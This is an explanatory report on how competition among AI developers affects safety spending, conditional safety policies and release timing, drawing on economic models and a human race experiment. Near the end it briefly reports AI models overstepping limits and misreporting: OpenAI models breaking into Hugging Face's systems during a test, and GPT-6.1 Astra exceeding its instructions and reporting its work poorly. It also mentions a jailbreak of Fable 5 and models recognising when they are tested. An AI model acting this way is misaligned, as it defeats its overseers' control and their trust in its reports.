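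A firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, this could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions. But an executive who simply wanted rules that hurt smaller rivals would behave in much the same way.

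Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner in this model, but they reduce the risk if there are few firms and increase it if there are many. A limit on compute could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms by taking away resources they would have used for safety. The economists are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one company, because they expect rivals to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed.

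Polborn, one of the three, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model in which the race is most reckless with two competitors and becomes less so as more join. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and looser restrictions make it stronger. A catastrophe follows if any player goes beyond an unknown limit, so the risk depends only on the most reckless player's choice. A player more careful than the rest would lose strength without making anyone safer, so all players end up at the same level of restriction.

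With N players, the benefit of loosening safety precautions a little further is proportional to (N − 1) ÷ N². This is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. When there are many players, a slightly stronger product seldom changes who wins, while the added danger stays the same. A lone developer would still be the safest because it would have nobody to beat.

In Polborn's earlier model, firms give up only strength to be safer, and a newcomer adds no danger unless it is more reckless than everyone else. In the later model, safety uses up resources that firms need for speed. The second assumption fits frontier developers better, because testing takes staff and compute. The earlier model is still a useful warning against assuming that each new company increases the danger.

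### When competition pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which one provider sells access to a language model and several firms build products on it. A travel agency, for instance, might use the model for a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Such accidents lead to fines or damage the agency's reputation. The agency can reduce the accidents by collecting more data and training the model further.

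Safety then works like any other way of cutting costs. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors. Each firm counts this business as a gain, although it only moves from one firm to another. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, a saving on accidents is worth 2.3 times as much to one firm acting alone as it would be if the firms shared their profits. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated.

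Firms with more competitors don't necessarily spend more on safety. Each additional firm lowers the sales of the others, and a firm with smaller sales has fewer accidents to prevent. In Tsoy's model, each firm's own spending on safety falls as the number of firms grows, while the provider's spending rises because more customers benefit from it.

The provider may still spend too little on safety. A safer AI model helps every firm that uses it, but the provider bargains with each firm over fees and receives only part of the benefit. Together, the firms would be willing to pay more, but no single firm can arrange this. Frontier developers correspond to the provider in Tsoy's model, so its favorable results apply mainly to their business customers. The model also has only one provider, so it includes no race at the frontier, and it excludes catastrophic risks.

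| Model | What companies choose | Who pays for an accident | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety, at the cost of speed | Every team | Usually more danger |
| Gan | Speed, with a fixed safety share | Every developer | A faster race |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, while safety improves by itself | Both firms | Only two firms |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed or safety, from a fixed pool | Everyone | More danger |
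| Polborn | How far to loosen restrictions | Every player | Less danger beyond two |
| Tsoy | Spending on safety | The firm using the model | Each firm spends less, the provider more |

Much of the disagreement depends on who is harmed by a failure and when. If a chatbot insults a customer, the company that runs it soon loses business to competitors, so a careful company has an advantage. If an AI escapes everyone's control, the careful company suffers as much as the careless one, so caution brings no advantage over rivals and may lose the company its lead. A developer can face both incentives at once, and might test thoroughly for errors that would embarrass its customers but too little for dangers that would affect the whole world.

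How the prize is divided also matters. In Tsoy's model, firms share a market in which a slightly worse product still sells, while in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams get nothing for coming second. The leads measured so far have often lasted only weeks, which seems closer to Tsoy's market. But developers may still act as if the winner will take everything if they expect automated research to give one company a permanent advantage.

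### An experiment with human players

Equations describe what calculating companies would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online and matched in 172 pairs. Each player took the role of a company in a technology race and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward by one step, an unsafe one by 1.5. The player also earned a small amount each round:

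| Player's choice | If the rival chose safe | If the rival chose unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got half each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

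Even at 90%, players have a strong incentive to choose unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 units. If both always choose unsafe, they can expect about 7 units each.

Players chose unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction came true. The difference between the 60% and 90% groups was practically zero (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group later, and it had a much larger share of South African players.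 The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The results about rivalry come from unplanned analyses. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Among players who had just chosen the safe option themselves, the figure was 1.9. In a planned type of analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the figure fell to 1.3 and could have been due to chance. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

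Players who were behind chose unsafe more often, but only in some situations. If both players had just chosen safe, each step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, leaders were estimated to be more likely to choose unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, being behind had no clear association with unsafe choices, partly because unsafe choices put players ahead, so the leaders included many of the biggest risk-takers. The word "drives" in the paper's title is too strong, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these associations as causal.

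The experiment makes it plausible that people may take risks because a rival does, even if they have no particular taste for risk. That would fit the race dynamics that critics of the AI industry fear. But a player with £2 at stake decides alone within two minutes, while a developer has a board, safety staff, customers and lawyers, any of whom may object. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a real AI accident could harm other people. That might make a company more careful, or less careful if it counts only its own losses.

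Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less careful. Testing that would require a comparison group whose members play the same game alone, with the same payments and risk of a setback.

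## Safety spending and safety rules tied to rivals

Gan's model gives every developer a safety budget of 5% of its compute. The best recent figure from a real developer is 6%, which is the share of counted compute that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) attributed to safety research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the count covered a single week in July, and a large training run that week could have changed the share substantially. METR's planned check of the split never took place.

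### Why safety spending is hard to count

The share of compute a developer devotes to safety depends on whether it is measured against all its compute or only its research compute. A developer that uses 60 units for customers, 35 for capability research and 5 for safety research devotes 5% of its total compute to safety, but 12.5% of its research compute. If it buys more chips to serve new customers, the first figure falls even though safety research still gets 5 units.

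A bigger difficulty is that much safety work also makes models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* described this as a safety project that turned out to make chatbots good. If a company spends 4% of its compute on work that only makes models safer and 8% on work that also makes them more useful, it can truthfully report any safety share from 4% to 12%.

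Compute is also a poor measure of safety effort. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of the chips may support a large share of the researchers. Headcount is an imperfect measure too, because models now do some of the work. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week for further checks, and only about 50 reach a human reviewer. This monitoring is a safety expense, but it takes few staff and isn't research.

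*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job their chips run, with details such as the model and data used, and classify each job as capability work or something else. Dean and Larsen concede that a company could game the basic version, but argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to check whether capability research had fallen from 66% of compute to 20%, as in their example. It would be much less useful for checking safety research, because the error could be as large as the safety budget.

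There are economic reasons to expect too little safety spending. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) points out that safety research has high upfront costs and that competitors can use many of the results for free. A race for market share also draws research money towards products. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, recommends compulsory insurance as part of the remedy, but the argument about costs doesn't depend on that recommendation.

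### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 in 2025. If the compute secured by July 2023 was roughly what OpenAI ran that year, the promised 20% would have equalled about 2% of its compute in 2025. That figure would be higher if the secured compute also included contracts for chips not yet delivered.

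OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently never got the 20% share of computing power it was promised. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month. He wrote that his group had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic.

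The other figures that developers or their former staff have made public are hard to compare:

| Date | Developer | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | 20% of compute secured so far | A promise for four years |
| October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with philanthropists | Over $10 million | Grants to outside researchers |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Grants to outside researchers |
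| August 2024 | OpenAI | About 16 people, down from about 30 | A former employee's estimate of staff working on the safety of AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | $25 billion | A promise covering both health and protection against AI risks |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | 6% of compute counted | Actual use in one week |

Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers do not appear to have published a comparable share, so the figures cannot show whether safety budgets have shrunk as competition has grown. Only OpenAI's promise can be checked against what happened afterwards, and there other work took priority over the safety team's when chips were scarce.

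### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Developers also publish rules on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first set, from September 2023, was called a Responsible Scaling Policy. Its central commitment, as quoted by PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

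The promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote extended the exception to cases where any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards if it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

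In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to follow the stricter recommendations only in certain situations:

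1. Anthropic has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
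3. A competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company said in November had been met. This arguably fulfils half of the first condition. The other half would require clear evidence that no competitor was close, but OpenAI's best public model soon matched Anthropic's, and developers keep their unreleased models secret. The second commitment lapses if even one competitor with a highly capable model is careless.

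If none of these situations applies, Anthropic may go ahead with a model even when it considers the risk from the whole industry high, by arguing that its own model adds little to the dangers other models already pose. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors and an account of its efforts to get regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors.

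Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as it made explicit in an April revision of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). It did something similar on 30 November, when Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current.

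### What the other developers wrote

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to "adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI later said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

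The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more broadly that the framework isn't "much of a commitment" because it leaves OpenAI too much leeway.

| Developer | Date of the wording | How the rule depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | The strictest promises apply only with a clear lead or if all relevant rivals are careful |
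| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the rules may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | It stops development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe and it cannot reduce the risk |
| SpaceXAI, then called xAI | August 2025 | Its main numerical limits do not refer to rivals |

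The word "uniquely" makes Meta's rule depend on competitors' models, though the rule does not mention competitors directly. Meta's model is no longer uniquely helpful once another company has released one that would help just as much with a biological weapon.

A safety rule can be weak even if it doesn't depend on what rivals do. For example, one of xAI's limits was that its models should lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure.

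### Whether such clauses make sense

Anthropic's defence is that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while the others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its influence and ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

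Conditional promises can even encourage restraint, as the threat of a renewed race does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic's second commitment is a little like this, because Anthropic offers to be as careful as its competitors.

OpenAI's clause is harder to defend on these grounds, because it could let the weakest protections set everyone's standard. Suppose a careless developer's safeguards stop 80% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and OpenAI's stop 99%. If OpenAI cuts its figure to 85%, it is still more protective than its rival. But if an attacker tries each model once and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting help rises from 21% to 32%. OpenAI's own condition about overall risk should rule that out. If the attacker can keep trying the weaker model until it works, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards adds no risk. The case for the clause therefore depends on how easily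 dangerous users can switch to the worst model. That is an empirical question, and OpenAI would be judging it for itself while having a commercial interest in the answer.

Companies can also disagree about whose safeguards are better. If OpenAI and Google each judged the other's safeguards inadequate, each could cite the other as its reason to relax its own. An outside body that compared their safeguards would make this harder.

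Many outsiders regard the change at Anthropic as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The 2024 footnote weakens the charge that Anthropic reversed itself suddenly, although the policy's opening pages read as a much firmer promise. Even so, the exception widened from a rogue state to any careless competitor, and then became the ordinary rule.

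### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A typical trigger might be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

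Felstead still cited the promise as part of the Charter in 2025, but OpenAI has not publicly acted on it. It came closest in November 2023, when, according to press reports, its board asked Amodei about merging with Anthropic. The board had just dismissed Altman and needed a chief executive, but no merger followed.

OpenAI's promise lets the company decide for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and close to AGI. It also assumes that one project will be visibly ahead. When the lead changes this quickly, either company can reasonably say that the other isn't about to reach AGI "before we do". Anthropic's promise to slow down when it leads has the same weakness, so both promises are easy to keep and nearly useless when competition is close.

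### The "race to the top"

Amodei believes competition can also make companies safer. In his November essay, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which one developer shows that a responsible practice is possible and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He writes that he asks recruits to pass messages on to rival companies, and that these arouse interest "almost without fail". Outsiders can check how some practices spread, but not his claim about the messages.

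Training with human feedback is the best example of competition spreading a safety technique. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Leike, published an influential version in 2017. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT in 2022, and other chatbot makers soon did the same, since customers preferred the results. But the technique also made chatbots much more useful, which helped start the present race.

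Published safety frameworks spread differently. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed three months later, and Google DeepMind followed eight months after Anthropic. Imitation probably played a part, but the British government had also asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft as the summit opened. This timing suggests that they were responding more to the deadline than to competition for staff. Zhipu, now Z.ai, had made the same promise but missed the deadline.

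Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI wrote a separate document to show how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. The California law lets companies decide much of the framework's content, so they can comply and still tie their safeguards to what rivals do.

Public criticism led OpenAI, and then Anthropic, to drop terms that barred former employees from criticising them. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their shares unless they promised never to disparage the company. OpenAI released them from the promise within days. In July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them. Its current policy bars agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns.

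Competition for staff may have strengthened that criticism's effect, because researchers could leave, as Leike did. But his departure apparently did not persuade OpenAI to restore the 20%. A developer loses very little by giving up a contract clause, while a fifth of its chips is worth a lot of money. The race to the top seems to work best for practices that cost little or improve the product. It has worked much less well for promises to pause, because a developer that pauses could lose its lead to a competitor a few weeks behind.

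Amodei accepts that commercial pressure towards less safety is "very real". He also admits that Anthropic can influence other developers more if it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. As well as setting an example, the company aims to make AI safety a universal practice "backstopped by law", one of the five goals in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

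## Competition and the timing of releases

Outsiders rarely learn how much a developer spends on safety, but they know the day it releases each model. If competition makes developers less careful, some models should come out earlier than they would have without a rival. This is hard to prove, because nobody can observe when the same model would have come out without competition.

### What would show that a rival moved a date

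The best evidence that competition affected a release date comes from inside the company, such as a message ordering an earlier launch because of a competitor, or testimony that managers refused a request for more time. A planned date is nearly as useful, since anyone can compare it with the actual one. Testing cut short shows that a company was in a hurry, but the reason may have been a promise to customers or investors.

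Clusters of release dates are weaker evidence than they seem that developers respond to rivals' releases, because releases often fall close together by chance. If five developers each released one flagship a quarter on random days, about half of the releases would fall within a week of a rival's. With ten developers, the share would be 80%. Larger clusters are harder to attribute to chance, since four particular developers releasing on random days would all fall within 12 days of one another in only about one quarter in 120. Even then, they might have a common reason, such as a new generation of chips or a wish to launch before the holidays.

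In some older cases, both the release date and accounts from inside the company suggest that competition influenced the timing. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and one day before Microsoft presented its own chatbot. The New York Times had already reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

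Anthropic resisted the same pressure in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safety staff worried that the model could help someone make biological weapons. They offered to go without sleep and finish testing in 72 hours, but Dario Amodei told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late. This account comes largely from Amodei, who called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

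Competition from Google seems to have led OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 earlier than it otherwise would have. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) attributes Sam Altman's "code red" of December 2025 to Google's Gemini 3 and reports that employees who asked for a delay were overruled. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Qi doesn't identify the source of the report, and the employees may have wanted time to improve the model rather than to make it safer.

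### A model of releasing first

Qi's paper is a preprint, marked as preliminary, that treats release as a pre-emption game: two firms each want to move just before the other. Each firm's model improves with development time t, and the firm chooses when to release it:

profit = e^(−r × t) × quality at time t × market share

The first factor makes later income worth less. In Qi's worked example, r is 0.1 and quality is 1 − e^(−t), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The first firm to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%. The unit of time is arbitrary.

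1. A firm without a rival releases at 2.40, when quality has reached 0.91. After that, further improvement no longer makes up for the wait.
2. With a rival, waiting that long is risky. Whichever firm releases slightly earlier gets 70%, so each tries to go before the other.
3. The undercutting stops when going first pays no more than letting the rival go first and releasing a better model later. This happens at 0.38, when quality is only 0.32.

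The best release date for society is 2.64, because Qi assumes that a better model does less harm. Competition therefore leads firms to release much too early, and a larger advantage for the first firm leads them to release even earlier.

Qi predicts that releases will cluster, that the intervals between them will shrink as more developers reach the frontier, and that a developer with a big jump in capability will wait longer than one with a small improvement. A developer can also stage a release by giving a few customers access first to learn about the risks, which is more useful when the harm is less certain. Qi predicts that strong competition will shorten this first stage, because limited access limits sales.

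The prediction that releases will cluster doesn't follow from Qi's equations. If both firms released at 0.38, as Qi concludes, each would earn 0.15. A firm that instead let its rival go first and waited until 2.40 would earn 0.21, because its much better product would more than make up for its smaller share. The equations therefore imply one rushed release and one late, careful one.

Qi's assumption that quality and safety rise together is also doubtful for the models of 2026. It fits a chatbot whose risk comes from its mistakes, but a model that is better at finding software flaws is more dangerous if misused.

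### Release dates in 2025 and 2026

The table gives a selection of flagship releases, with the day of the month in brackets. It leaves out many smaller updates.

| Month | Models |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok 3 (17), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24), GPT-4.5 (27) |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25) |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 (5), o3 (16) |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (22) |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (9) |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (5), GPT-5 (7) |
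| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 (12), Grok 4.1 (17), Gemini 3 Pro (18), Claude Opus 4.5 (24) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (11) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5) |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (23), DeepSeek V4-Pro preview (24) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (9) |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (9), Kimi K3 (16) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (3) |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder (12), Gemini 4 Argon (13), Kimi K3.1 Pro (23) |
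| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (9), GPT-6.2 Astra (by 17) |

The best example of a cluster is November 2025, when four companies released frontier models within 12 days, though Qi gives the span as six. If each company had released one model a quarter on random days, the chance of at least one such cluster in two years would have been about one in 15. That is low enough to suggest that the dates were connected, but Qi picked out the cluster after it had happened, which weakens the evidence. Pairs of releases like those in other months would often occur by chance.

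Whether the intervals have shrunk depends on which models one counts. Qi notes that OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and only four more to reach GPT-4. But GPT-5 took another 29 months, and GPT-6 came just over a year later (AFP, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The versions in between have appeared much faster, and the OpenAI models in the table from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra came about two months apart on average. In September 2026 OpenAI also released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) calls this pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

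After a rival's launch, a developer with a nearly finished model can bring its own announcement forward by only days or weeks, mostly by shortening the final tests and repairs. OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra within eight days, but it can't have trained the model in that time.

### How long testers get

Outside testers report having less time to study models before release. In July 2026, some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they sometimes had days instead of weeks. Many also had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on use, so they couldn't finish large tests in time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but was giving some less than a week with o3.

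Testing has also become harder, so testers can learn less in the same number of days. Larger tests use more compute, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. To test whether a model can exploit unknown software flaws, a tester might have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because developers give testers access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". That may discourage testers from complaining publicly about a particular company. Axios doesn't say how many testers had lost time or with which developers.

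Anthropic describes a more thorough process for Fable 5 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company says that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. But total hours are a poor guide to how long testers had. Thirty people working full time supply 2,400 hours in two weeks, but they may still miss a problem that takes a month to appear.

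Shorter testing is consistent with competition speeding up releases, but more frequent releases would also shorten testing, even without a particular rival to beat, because the same few testers would have more models to examine. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need both the testing schedule a developer set before a rival's launch and the one it followed afterwards.

How long a developer waits before releasing a model is also becoming a less complete measure of caution. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model can do harm before release, during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models caused such harm in July.

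### Models held back

Developers and the American government delayed or restricted several models in 2026:

| Model | Who decided | Stated reason | How long | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic | It could exploit the software flaws it found | Still restricted in August | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | National security | 19 days off the market | OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 |
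| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, after the government raised concerns | Cybersecurity | Weeks, until 9 July | Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Possible "critical" ability in cyberattacks | Several weeks, until 3 September | Anthropic said it did not need to pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | It exceeded its instructions and reported its work poorly | Cancelled | Google, Meta, Moonshot and Anthropic released flagships |

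Anthropic offered Mythos to selected companies in the spring. According to MacRumors (2026), Anthropic kept the group small because the model could both find and exploit serious flaws. In June it released Fable 5, a safer version for the general public. Mythos 5, however, remained limited to partners in a programme called Glasswing, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

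The restriction hurt Anthropic somewhat, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed ahead in the public scores until Fable 5 appeared. It may also have helped the company, since offering a model to only a few partners attracts publicity and requires far fewer chips than offering it to everyone.

### The government's order on Fable 5

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that the company shut both models down for all customers because it had no reliable way to check every user. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of American export-control powers of this kind.

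The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The business site American Companies reports that Amazon researchers found the jailbreak and that Anthropic added a filter that stopped it in more than 99% of attempts.

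The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It withdrew the order on 30 June, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an "18-day standoff". Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

OpenAI could have used Anthropic's absence to win customers with a new model, but the government had asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI postponed the launch for weeks (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*) and released the model eight days after Fable 5 returned. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic gives reason to question the government's motives, but the request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about cyberattacks in general.

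Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 15 days after Fable 5's return. There is no public evidence that the order influenced Moonshot's release date, and the 34 days between the order and the release would have been far too short to develop the model from scratch. The order reduced the time Fable 5 was on the market before Kimi K3's release from 37 days to 18.

### Government review before release

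By August the Trump administration was working on a process for reviewing models before release and had briefed selected companies on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), officials had not decided how long a review would take, who would see the models or how much risk would be acceptable. OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra.

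Qi argues that a fixed waiting period for such a review would make models worse. A company would have to freeze its model on submission, and Qi claims that competitors would therefore submit earlier, less finished models to avoid losing their place. Qi's equations don't support this conclusion either. A waiting period reduces the profit from going first and from going second by the same factor, so the factor cancels out. Both firms would finish the same models at the same time as they would without a waiting period, and release them later.

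A minimum standard would still achieve more in Qi's model, because firms would have to keep improving their AI models until they met it. Something similar happened in the Fable 5 case, when Anthropic strengthened the safeguards while the model was off the market. But the government had published no standard beforehand, so the company couldn't have met one before launch. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear legal process based on technical facts.

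In September Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", three months after his administration had taken the country's most advanced public model off the market. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the administration mainly fears foreign access to the models. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), Congress and the administration are considering export controls and licences to keep the strongest models from competitors, especially China. Such rules might delay sales abroad without slowing development at home.

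### OpenAI's delays and the cancelled model

OpenAI first paused in July, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued.

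On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a "critical" cyberattack capability in GPT-6 Astra, and that its safety framework therefore required slower development. The company restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026) and released the model to a first group of customers on 3 September. OpenAI puts the delay at several weeks, but outsiders can't check this because the company had not published an earlier release date.

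OpenAI slowed down although its closest rival did not promise to do the same. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles.

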